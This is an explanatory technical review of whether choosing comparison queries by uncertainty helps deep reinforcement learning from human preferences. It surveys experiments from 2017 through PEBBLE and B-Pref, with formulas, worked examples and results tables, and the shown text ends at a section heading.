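# Does choosing queries by uncertainty help deep reinforcement learning from comparisons?

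## How an agent learns from comparisons and chooses what to ask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. It gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a game, the score can often serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable formula for the reward. For example, most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and velocities.

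Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward formula with a person's judgement. The person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and the agent learns from these answers. Early versions worked on small problems with hand-designed features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Developers have since used the same approach to train language models.

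The weak point of learning from comparisons is the effort needed to answer the questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. A training run can need hundreds or thousands of these choices. Asking about random clips seems wasteful because the system could already predict many of the answers. Active learning methods choose their own questions, and in this setting they usually ask the ones whose answers the system is least certain about. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly tested whether this works better than asking random questions, and the results vary from task to task.

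### The training loop

A preference-based system trains two neural networks side by side. The policy turns what the agent observes into actions. The reward model assigns a reward to each observation and action, and so stands in for the missing formula. Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores its experience in a replay buffer.
2. The system cuts segments of equal length from that experience, usually one to two seconds long, and forms pairs. A pair that goes to the teacher is a query.
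3. The teacher watches both segments and says which is better. The answer is a label.
4. The system refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's output as if it were the real reward, and the loop starts again.

In Christiano and colleagues' system, the teacher could also call the two segments equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, and the system then dropped the query. The steps ran at the same time, each feeding the next. Later systems mostly run them in turn. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a simulated four-legged robot practises for 30,000 time steps between feedback sessions. In the largest setting, the teacher gets 200 queries per session, with a limit of 2,000 labels for the whole run.

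In most experiments, the teacher is a script rather than a person. It picks whichever segment has the higher total true reward, which the experimenters know but is hidden from the agent. The script is instant and free, so researchers can repeat a run many times. They can also score the finished agent on the true reward.

Choosing queries is harder in this loop than in ordinary active learning, where the pool of unlabelled examples is fixed. Here the labels train the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and so the segments available for the next queries. Two runs that differ only in their selection rule therefore soon have different segments to choose from. The reward model's uncertainty estimates are also least reliable at the start, when it has learned the least and a good first batch of questions could save the most work.

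### From rewards to predicted preferences

The teacher supplies choices, but the agent needs numbers. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things that people compare in pairs. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $R(\sigma)$ for the reward model's output summed over every step of a segment. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is

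$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives about 0.73, and a lead of two units gives about 0.88. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a game in much the same way.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length, so the predicted preference stays the same. Two reward models can therefore assign different rewards but predict the same preferences for every possible query, which is a good reason to measure uncertainty on the predicted preferences instead of on the rewards.

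Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until its predictions match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the model gives the first segment a probability of 0.73. If the teacher agrees, the query adds about 0.31 to the loss (in natural logarithms). If the teacher disagrees it adds about 1.31, and the next round of fitting pulls the two totals towards each other or past each other.

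People also sometimes make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and prevents a single careless label from shifting the model much.

### The selection rules

Uniform sampling picks queries at random from the available pairs, with each pair equally likely. It needs no estimate of uncertainty and serves as the baseline for every other rule.

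The other rules score each pair and keep the pairs with the highest scores. Most of them need an ensemble of several reward models, trained on the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the labels. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities that the $M$ members assign to the first segment being preferred, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, which ranges from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin.

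Entropy sampling scores a pair by $h(\bar p)$, so it picks pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50:50. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced it to this setting. It can also run on a single reward model, as the benchmark version in *B-Pref* does.

Disagreement sampling scores a pair by the variance of the members' predictions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2,$$

and so picks the pairs over which the ensemble is most divided.

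Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function from hearing the answer. Computed from an ensemble, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m).$$

This formula comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011). A Bayesian learner holds a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. A question is valuable if its answer is expected to make the posterior much narrower. Computing this directly requires updating the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of a distribution over thousands of parameters is very hard to compute. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the fact that an answer gives as much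 information about the parameters as the parameters give about the answer. The learner can therefore work with the entropy of the answer, which is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers. Finding the best set of questions is still intractable (NP-hard), so in practice the learner picks the best single question each time.

All of these rules need a pool of candidate pairs to choose from. In *B-Pref*, the system draws a large batch of pairs uniformly at random, scores them, and sends the top scorers to the teacher. Active selection is a filter on top of uniform sampling, and its strength depends on how many pairs it discards. The open-source library imitation has a setting for the factor by which the system oversamples pairs before scoring them, and at a factor of one the filter has no effect because it discards nothing.

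### A worked example with three reward models

In this example, an ensemble of three models makes predictions for four candidate pairs of segments. Each row shows the three models' predicted probabilities that the first segment is preferred.

| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
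| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Pairs A and B both average 0.5, so entropy sampling gives each the maximum score of 1 bit and can't distinguish them. On pair A, all three models predict that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either segment. On pair B, one model gives the first segment a 0.9 chance of being preferred and another gives it 0.1, so the answer will be evidence against one of them. The variance for pair B is $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3 \approx 0.107$. The individual models' entropies for pair B are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the information gain is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits. Both the variance and the information gain are zero for pair A.

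The subtraction separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the teacher's answers, which more labels can't remove. By this calculation, the 1 bit of uncertainty about pair B is 0.35 bits epistemic and 0.65 bits aleatoric, while the 1 bit about pair A is all aleatoric.

A pair like A arises easily, for instance when the two clips are almost the same. Liu and colleagues give the matching result for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features. The information in a query is $P(1-P)$ multiplied by the square of the difference between the two clips' features (a matrix when there is more than one feature). The first factor is largest at 50:50, but the second is zero for identical clips, so comparing them gives no information.

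This weakness of entropy sampling seems to matter mainly when the labels are noisy. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial problem with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and entropy sampling did badly there because it ignores the model's information about noise. On many of their real datasets it did as well as information gain, which they took as a sign that those datasets were mostly free of noise. A scripted teacher that always picks the segment with the higher true reward adds no noise either. When all three models predict 0.5 for such a teacher's answer, the uncertainty comes from the Bradley-Terry formula and from what the models haven't yet learned, so the label may still be worth having. Entropy sampling should therefore do better in an experiment with a perfectly consistent script than in one with a fallible person.

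Disagreement and information gain both rank pair B first, but disagreement ranks C above D and information gain ranks D above C. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, though people often treat them that way. When the models' predictions differ only slightly, information gain is roughly proportional to the variance divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the same variance counts for more when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1. In pair D, two models are almost sure that the second segment will win, and one gives the first segment a real chance. An answer in favour of the first segment would be unlikely, but it would be strong evidence against the two confident models.

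Some systems use the members' votes instead of their probabilities. Each model votes for one segment, and if a fraction $v$ of them votes for the first, the variance is $v(1-v)$. With three models, the variance is 0 if the vote is unanimous and $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$ if it splits two to one. If more candidate pairs have split votes than the session has room for, the system must choose among them some other way, such as at random. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used votes from seven models, which allows four distinct values of the variance.

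Voting also discards how confident each prediction is. Predictions of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 get the same score, 2/9, as predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99, although the variance of the probabilities is under 0.0001 for the first set and about 0.21 for the second. Houlsby and colleagues criticized an older method, query by committee, for the same reason, and it failed on their noisy dataset in the same way as entropy sampling.

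The word "disagreement" in a paper can therefore refer to more than one rule. The imitation library offers three, which measure the variance of the vote, the probability, or the logit. The logit, which is the default, is the difference in total reward between the segments before the formula converts it to a probability. Pair C has a higher variance than pair D in the vote and the probability, but D has a higher variance in the logit, at about 2.7 against 0.5. So two teams that both report testing disagreement sampling may have asked their teachers quite different questions.

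### Why an ensemble is only a crude posterior

The information-gain formula is exact if the ensemble members are a large random sample from the true posterior. In practice, an ensemble is small, and its members are not strictly a sample from that posterior. Lee and colleagues used three models in *B-Pref*, which is too few to reveal much about the shape of a distribution over every reward function a network can express.

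A deeper problem is how the ensemble's members are produced. A posterior weights each reward function by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the labels. Training instead pushes each network towards a single good fit, so the spread between the finished networks depends on their random starting weights, the length of training and, in some systems, resampling of the labels. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on labels drawn at random with replacement, so some labels could repeat and others could be left out. Shin and colleagues found that different random starting weights alone produced a diverse enough set. Both methods produce a spread, but neither guarantees that it matches the posterior's. Networks with the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong way to behaviour that no label covers, and the ensemble then shows low uncertainty where it should be high.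 They can also differ over details that the labels will never settle.

Zhou and Biyik describe ensembles as "not strictly motivated by Bayesian principles" but popular because they are simple. Christiano and colleagues called their own selection rule "a crude approximation". Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for networks of this size. Even a posterior assumed to be Gaussian needs a covariance for every pair of weights. The reward models in *B-Pref* are small by current standards, with three layers of 256 units, yet each has more than 130,000 weights, so the covariance matrix would have some 17 billion entries. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate posteriors that are feasible to compute and closer to the exact posterior than a handful of networks is.

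Choosing questions in batches adds a further approximation. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that information gain was originally a rule for choosing one question at a time, with the learner retraining after each answer. Retraining a deep network that often takes too long, so systems usually select a batch of the top-scoring questions at once. If the ensemble disagrees about one moment in the agent's gait, the 200 highest-scoring questions may include dozens of near-copies of that moment, and once the teacher has judged a few of them, the rest add little. Uniform sampling doesn't favor near-copies in this way because it spreads its questions over everything the agent has done, which is one reason it is harder to outperform than it seems.

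### What an answer is worth to the agent

Even if the posterior were perfect and the system asked one question at a time, information gain would still be a slightly wrong target, because the labels are meant to produce a good agent, and learning about the reward is only a means to that. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons, points out that choosing queries for information about the reward may produce precise values for states the agent already knows to avoid. For example, in training a walking robot, the members of the ensemble may disagree sharply about which of two falls is worse. The answer would be very informative about the reward, but an agent that has learned to stay upright would walk no differently afterwards.

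The ideal quantity is the expected value of information. Lee, Smith and Abbeel define it as the improvement in the agent that comes from optimizing it against the reward model which results from the query. In symbols, for a query $q$ and existing labels $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, \mathcal{D})\, V\big(\mathcal{D} \cup \{(q,y)\}\big) - V(\mathcal{D}),$$

where $V(\mathcal{D})$ is the return, or total reward, to expect from the best policy that one can choose on the strength of the labels $\mathcal{D}$. A question whose every possible answer leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged is worth nothing, however uncertain the answer.

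Computing this formula is infeasible in deep reinforcement learning. For each candidate pair and each of its two possible answers, the system would have to refit the reward model, train a new agent on it, and estimate how well that agent performs over all the ways it might behave. With 1,000 candidate pairs, this would require 2,000 complete training runs before the teacher saw the first query.

In simpler problems, a computer can calculate the value of a comparison exactly. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does this when searching for the best input to an unknown function, where the value is a sum of two terms. The exact calculation is possible because a Gaussian model gives a formula for how each answer would shift the predictions, and because picking the best input afterwards requires no training. Early work on reinforcement learning from preferences used problems that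 were almost as simple. *APRIL* (2012) replaced the exact value with an estimate that needs less computation, the approximate expected utility of selection, and tested it on artificial problems in which the teacher's utility was a weighted sum of 10 to 100 features. The estimate tracked the exact value well, but random selection did comparatively better as the number of features rose, so the method may help less with neural networks.

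There is still a case for choosing queries by how much information they provide. Houlsby and colleagues compared their rule with two methods that directly aim to reduce errors on the final test. It matched one and beat the other with much less computation, and without seeing the test questions in advance. But their learner's final task was to predict the same kind of labels it had queried. A reward model has to guide an agent that searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, and the model can be right on average across the replay buffer but wrong about that behaviour.

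### Two ways to report a gain

Researchers can compare selection rules by fixing the label budget and measuring how well each agent performs, or by fixing a level of performance and counting the labels each rule needs to reach it. Lee and colleagues take the first approach in *B-Pref*. They measure normalized return, which is the agent's true reward divided by that of the same kind of agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the agent does as well learning from comparisons as it would from the true reward. Houlsby and colleagues took the second approach. They counted how many more labels each rival method needed than information gain did to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from labelling the entire pool.

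The same result can look large by one figure and small by the other. If uniform sampling reaches a normalized return of 0.80 after 1,000 labels and 0.84 after 2,000, an active rule that reaches 0.84 after 1,000 raises the return by only 5% but halves the number of labels needed to reach 0.84. When the learning curve is steep, the gain in return looks larger than the saving in labels. If uniform sampling climbs from 0.3 at 500 labels to 0.6 at 600, a rule that reaches 0.6 at 500 doubles the return but saves only one label in six.

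For a team that pays its teachers, the number of labels saved is more useful than the return at a fixed budget, but measuring it requires runs at many budgets, and most papers report return at only one or a few. Their results therefore depend heavily on which budgets they choose. If there are enough labels for uniform sampling to match training on the true reward, a better rule can hardly improve the return, even if it would have reached the same return with half as many labels. Every rule also looks equally bad when there are too few labels for any agent to learn the task.

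## The first Atari and MuJoCo tests, 2017 and 2018

The first test of disagreement sampling in deep reinforcement learning was a side experiment. Christiano and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a deep network could learn difficult tasks from comparisons. They used eight control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent moves the joints of simple robots, and seven Atari video games, played from the screen image. Their standard system included disagreement sampling, and they tested its effect by removing it.

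### Taking the system apart

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time and see how much worse it does. Christiano and colleagues tried six changes:

| Condition | Change from the full system |
|---|---|
| Random queries | Uniform sampling instead of disagreement sampling |
| No ensemble | One reward model instead of three, and uniform sampling |
| No online queries | The teacher gives all the labels at the beginning of training |
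| No regularization | No penalty on large weights in the reward model |
| No segments | Single time steps instead of clips (MuJoCo only) |
| Target | The reward model learns from each segment's true total reward instead of from comparisons |

A scripted teacher answered every query in these runs. The MuJoCo agents had 700 labels each, and their curves are averages of five runs. The Atari agents had 5,500 labels, with three runs per curve.

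For each query it needed, the full system drew ten candidate pairs, then kept the tenth of the pool on which the three reward models' predictions varied most. Later researchers have interpreted this rule in two ways. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) treats the predictions as votes for one segment or the other. Clarke's Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), treats them as probabilities. With only three models, counting votes would leave many candidates tied.

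Only the "random queries" condition tests the selection rule by itself, because it keeps all three reward models and changes only how pairs are chosen. The "no ensemble" condition also used uniform sampling, since disagreement between models can't be measured with only one. The gap between "no ensemble" and "random queries" therefore measures what the ensemble contributes, while the gap between "no ensemble" and the full system combines the effects of the ensemble and the selection rule.

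The ensemble also helps in ways unrelated to choosing queries. The agent trains on the average of the three models' rewards, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Each model learned from only about 63% of the labels because the system held back the rest to check for overfitting. If it held back a different random set for each model, about 95% of the labels were used to train at least one of the three, whereas a single model with the same arrangement would have missed more than a third. Someone comparing the full system with a single model and uniform sampling could easily attribute these benefits to the selection rule.

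### What disagreement sampling did

Christiano and colleagues write of disagreement sampling that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They published the comparison as learning curves, without a table of scores, and their text doesn't name the tasks on which it helped or hurt. Clarke reports that disagreement sampling improved performance on some tasks, made no significant difference on others, and worsened performance on the rest.

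These results are evidence against assuming that disagreement sampling can only help, but they aren't enough to estimate the size of its effect. With three or five runs per condition, some of the differences may be chance.

Disagreement sampling can do worse than uniform sampling only by favouring pairs that are less useful than average, such as many near-copies of one moment, or pairs of bad outcomes whose order makes no difference to the agent. It filters randomly drawn pairs, so if its choices were unrelated to usefulness, it would do as well as uniform sampling. Christiano and colleagues attributed the result to their crude approximation of uncertainty and suggested the expected value of information as a better target. They didn't report which pairs the rule had picked, so their experiment doesn't show whether the rule estimated uncertainty poorly or whether uncertainty was the wrong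 thing to estimate.

### How much the rule could have changed

Several features of the experiment left little room for uncertainty-based selection to help. Before training began, the system collected 175 of the 700 MuJoCo labels and 500 of the 5,500 Atari labels on clips from a policy with random weights. Untrained reward models differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement carries no information about the task. Selection could therefore have improved the choice of at most 525 queries on MuJoCo and 5,000 on Atari.

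The system also sent queries more often early in training. On MuJoCo, the labelling rate had halved after two million time steps. This gave the agent a usable reward early on, but concentrated the queries when the uncertainty estimates were weakest.

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed. By the end of a run, the system had discarded 2,500 of its 5,500 labels. A well-chosen early question could still help the agent at the time, but its answer didn't stay in the training data.

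The label budget is probably the biggest limitation of the MuJoCo tests. With 700 labels, the full system nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, and with 1,400 it did slightly better than that agent, so there was little left to gain at 700. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with 350 labels, where better-chosen queries could have made more difference, but they ran the ablations only at 700.

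Christiano and colleagues also ran the ablations only with the scripted teacher. Their human teachers were contractors who took three to five seconds to answer an average query. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. The paper suggests human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons. Choosing queries by uncertainty could increase error and inconsistency if the pairs with uncertain reward predictions are also hard for people to judge. The experiment could not test this because it had no human run with uniform sampling.

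### Timing and clip length mattered more

Collecting all the labels at the start hurt performance much more obviously. Early labels cover only the behaviour of an agent that can't yet do the task. From these, the reward model learns only part of the true reward, and the agent then finds behaviour that scores well on that part and badly on the rest. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The Atari agents in this condition had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, which seems too small a difference to explain such behaviour.

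This result affects how to interpret the random baseline in the comparison of selection rules. Uniform sampling during training draws at random from the agent's current behaviour, so the queries change as the agent improves. Disagreement sampling therefore had to improve on a baseline whose queries already covered relevant behaviour, which is one of the main advantages people expect from active learning.

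Segment length also had a large effect on performance. The MuJoCo clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. When Christiano and colleagues replaced them with single time steps, they judged that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

For a human teacher, the best clip length also depends on judging time. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their judging time rose roughly linearly with the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip in this linear range, by which point people had already understood the scene. *LEMUR* (2026) similarly reports that, in a more recent system, the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered significantly more than which segments the system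 chose.

### The return to uniform sampling

A year later, a team that included three of the 2017 authors dropped disagreement sampling. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing. They used nine games: six from the 2017 set, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a long way before it finds any reward. Their agent was based on the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action, while the 2017 Atari agent adjusted its policy directly. They trained a single reward model and ran each experiment three times with budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

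Ibarz and colleagues picked all their queries by uniform sampling. They write that they would ideally have used the reward model's uncertainty, but that the 2017 ensemble method "did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed down the reward model updates". This is thin evidence, though people often cite it as a second negative result. They give no scores to support it in the main text or the eight appendices, and they don't say which games or how many runs it rests on. One appendix lists seven ideas that failed, but selection by ensemble isn't among them. The sentence could refer to new experiments with the DQN agent or only to the 2017 ones. PEBBLE later agreed with it for simple tasks.

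As for the complaint about speed, nearly all the extra computation comes from training the ensemble. Between rounds of questions, the reward model trained on 6,250 batches of 16 labelled pairs, or 100,000 pairs counting repeats. Three models would have processed 300,000. Scoring the candidates would have added very little by comparison, because the full schedule averaged about 13 queries per round after the first 500 labels. A pool ten times as large would hold 130 pairs, so three models would make 390 predictions. Entropy sampling needs only one reward model and would have avoided the extra training, but neither team reported trying it.

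Saving labels was also worth little money at the time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, a rule that halved the labels needed would save $18 per run, less than the cost of the computing. They concluded that reducing labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The savings would be larger for a task that only a well-paid expert could judge.

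### What extra labels were worth

Ibarz and colleagues also published a table that helps explain the weak results on Atari, although they included it to compare the two kinds of agent. It gives each system's scores at two label budgets, without expert recordings.

| Game | 2017 system, 3,300 labels | 2017 system, 5,500 labels | 2018 system, 3,400 labels | 2018 system, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
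| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 2017 and 2018 systems also differ in their agents and number of reward models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement sampling versus uniform sampling. Comparing label budgets within each system is more useful. In the 2017 system, two-thirds more labels raised the score on only two of the six games, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In the 2018 system, doubling the labels raised three scores, left one unchanged and lowered two.

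Choosing better queries is a way to get the benefit of more labels without collecting them. If 2,200 extra labels made no difference on BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro and Pong, an ablation at 5,500 labels could hardly have shown a gain there, however good the selection rule, though it could still have shown harm. The reasons extra labels didn't help differed by game. In Pong and BeamRider, the agent's scores were already close to what an agent could reach with the true reward. In Enduro, a driving game, the 2017 agent almost never passed another car by chance, so the scripted teacher had no good driving to reward.

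On some games, changing the behaviour in the pool had a much larger effect than changing the number of labels. On Q\*bert, the 2018 agents with expert recordings and the smallest label budget outscored agents with six times as many labels but no recordings. The recordings also trained the policy directly, so better queries can't explain the whole gain. But on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without recordings made no progress, so a selection rule, which can only choose among things the agent has done, had no useful behaviour to choose from.

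In Enduro, too, a query can be uncertain and nearly useless. The game awards points continuously for speed, so two almost identical clips may differ by a single point, and the scripted teacher then prefers one instead of calling a tie. The 2018 reward model never learned to predict these choices. Its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value, yet it had learned the events that mattered, such as crashes, and the agent drove well. A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50:50 would probably keep selecting these almost identical clips.

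### Looking for the cause

Clarke's thesis is the most direct attempt to explain the mixed results of 2017. It tests seven possible causes, including large batches of queries, poor uncertainty estimates and tasks that are too easy. The experiments use an ensemble of five reward models, a scripted teacher and, as in 2017, ten candidates for every query. Clarke counted how many labels each query-selection rule needed before the agent solved the task.

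Most of the tests used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Clarke compared uniform sampling with information gain, disagreement sampling, entropy sampling and a fourth rule, the variation ratio, which scores a pair by $1 - \max(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$. With only two possible answers, the variation ratio ranks pairs in the same order as entropy sampling. Over 20 runs each, none of the rules was significantly better than uniform sampling. The conclusion was the same when Clarke used uniform sampling with the full ensemble, to make sure that any gain would come from selection, and when Clarke replaced the ensemble with dropout, which varies one network's predictions by switching off random parts of it.

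Using a cruder or finer rule made no difference on this task, which counts against Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that their approximation was the problem. This result doesn't show that ensembles are good enough in general, but Zhou and Biyik later found a statistically significant advantage for active selection with an ensemble.

Two other changes did help. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch reduced how many labels were needed under both uniform sampling and information gain. Asking one question at a time instead of ten helped information gain, as expected from the problem of near-copies.

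Clarke then exaggerated that problem by adding 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 candidates. Uniform sampling wasted about half its queries on copies and did badly, while information gain did about as well as before. The uncertainty estimates were therefore good enough for identifying a question the teacher had already answered. Clarke suggests that information gain didn't help on ordinary CartPole because the task is too easy. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, before the ensemble could produce reliable estimates.

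The result was different on a harder task, where the agent had to reach a goal next to a cell of lava in a grid of 16 cells. Clarke simulated an agent moving at random and found that about 95% of its clips earned no reward, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. On this task, active selection with one question at a time needed fewer labels than uniform sampling, although Clarke ran each rule only three times. Information gain did worse with batches of ten questions than with one question at a time.

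If 1% of clips reach the goal, about 2% of random pairs contain such a clip. Five random queries will include 0.1 of these pairs on average, but a pool of 50 candidates will include one, which a good filter can find. If only one clip in 10,000 reached the goal, even the pool would almost always miss it. Clarke therefore expects active selection to help when informative clips are uncommon but still turn up in the pool, and when the task needs enough labels for the uncertainty estimates to become useful. Enduro in 2017 is an example of a game that fails the first condition. CartPole fails the second more clearly than Pong, which needs far more labels.

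The variation ratio did significantly worse than disagreement sampling on the lava task, which surprised Clarke. Ties are a likely reason. Because 95% of clips earn no reward, about 90% of random pairs are ties. Once the reward models have learned to recognize ties, they all predict 50:50 for them. The variation ratio and entropy sampling then rank these pairs first, while disagreement sampling ranks them last. Entropy sampling can therefore do badly even with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes, if the task has enough ties, as Atari games with rare rewards do.

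Clarke's best results also depended on a procedure that would be hard to use in the Atari systems. After every answer, the reward model started again from random weights and trained on all the labels so far. That means a few dozen short training runs on CartPole, but it would mean up to 6,800 with the 2018 budget, each for a network learning to interpret the screen from scratch.

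## PEBBLE and the B-Pref benchmark, 2021

In 2021, a group at the University of California, Berkeley published two papers that tested query selection on a much harder task than Clarke's, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. *PEBBLE* introduced a learning system, and *B-Pref* used that system in a benchmark with imperfect scripted teachers. In both, the robot learned to walk better with queries selected by uncertainty than with queries sampled uniformly. Later researchers have cited this work both for and against selecting queries by uncertainty, partly because the results on easier tasks were different.

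### How PEBBLE learns

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy agents, which learn only from fresh experience and then discard it. This is wasteful, but it avoids training on rewards that went out of date when the reward model changed.

PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy learner that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. It therefore needs much less practice to learn a task than an on-policy learner. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer. A single new label can therefore change what the agent learns from behaviour recorded long before the label was given.

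PEBBLE also explores before the first query. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the task:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s$ among a set of states the agent has visited. The farther the agent is from anything it has done before, the more it earns. In *B-Pref*, this phase lasts 10,000 time steps.

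Exploration affects query selection by making the behaviour in the pool of clips more varied. The 2017 system used a quarter of its MuJoCo labels on clips from a policy with random weights, and most of those clips presumably looked much alike. A more varied pool gives a selection rule more to choose from, but it also improves the queries that uniform sampling draws, so exploration doesn't obviously favour either method.

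### The sampling test in PEBBLE

In the main sampling test, Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling on Quadruped-walk, a walking task for a four-legged robot. They ran each sampling method ten times. Each agent had 1,400 queries, which a scripted teacher answered without mistakes. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling.

They found no extra gain on two simpler tasks, in which a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah" have to move forward, and noted that this matched what Ibarz and colleagues had reported on Atari. On Meta-world, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the rules made little difference on the simpler tasks, and uncertainty-based sampling was generally better on the others. Like Christiano and colleagues, they published these comparisons as learning curves without a table of scores.

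Scores from later work help show how Quadruped differs from the two simpler robots. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PEBBLE with disagreement sampling five times at each of several label budgets. The last column gives PEBBLE's average return divided by that of SAC trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | Return (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of SAC's return |
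|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 0.22 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 0.41 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 0.37 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 0.64 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 0.53 |

Quadruped needed 1,000 labels to reach a share that Walker and Cheetah reached with 150 or fewer. Its robot has twelve joint controls, twice as many as the other two, so the reward model has more to learn. The result therefore fits Clarke's suggestion that the ensemble needs a fair number of labels before its uncertainty estimates become useful, and 150 may be too few on Walker.

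The table also shows why "no gain on simple tasks" may depend on the label budget. Walker's return nearly triples between 60 and 150 labels, and a query-selection rule that made 100 labels as useful as 150 would raise its average return from 389 to 571. If the budget were large enough to learn a good gait under any rule, that same rule would show no advantage.

### Teachers that make mistakes

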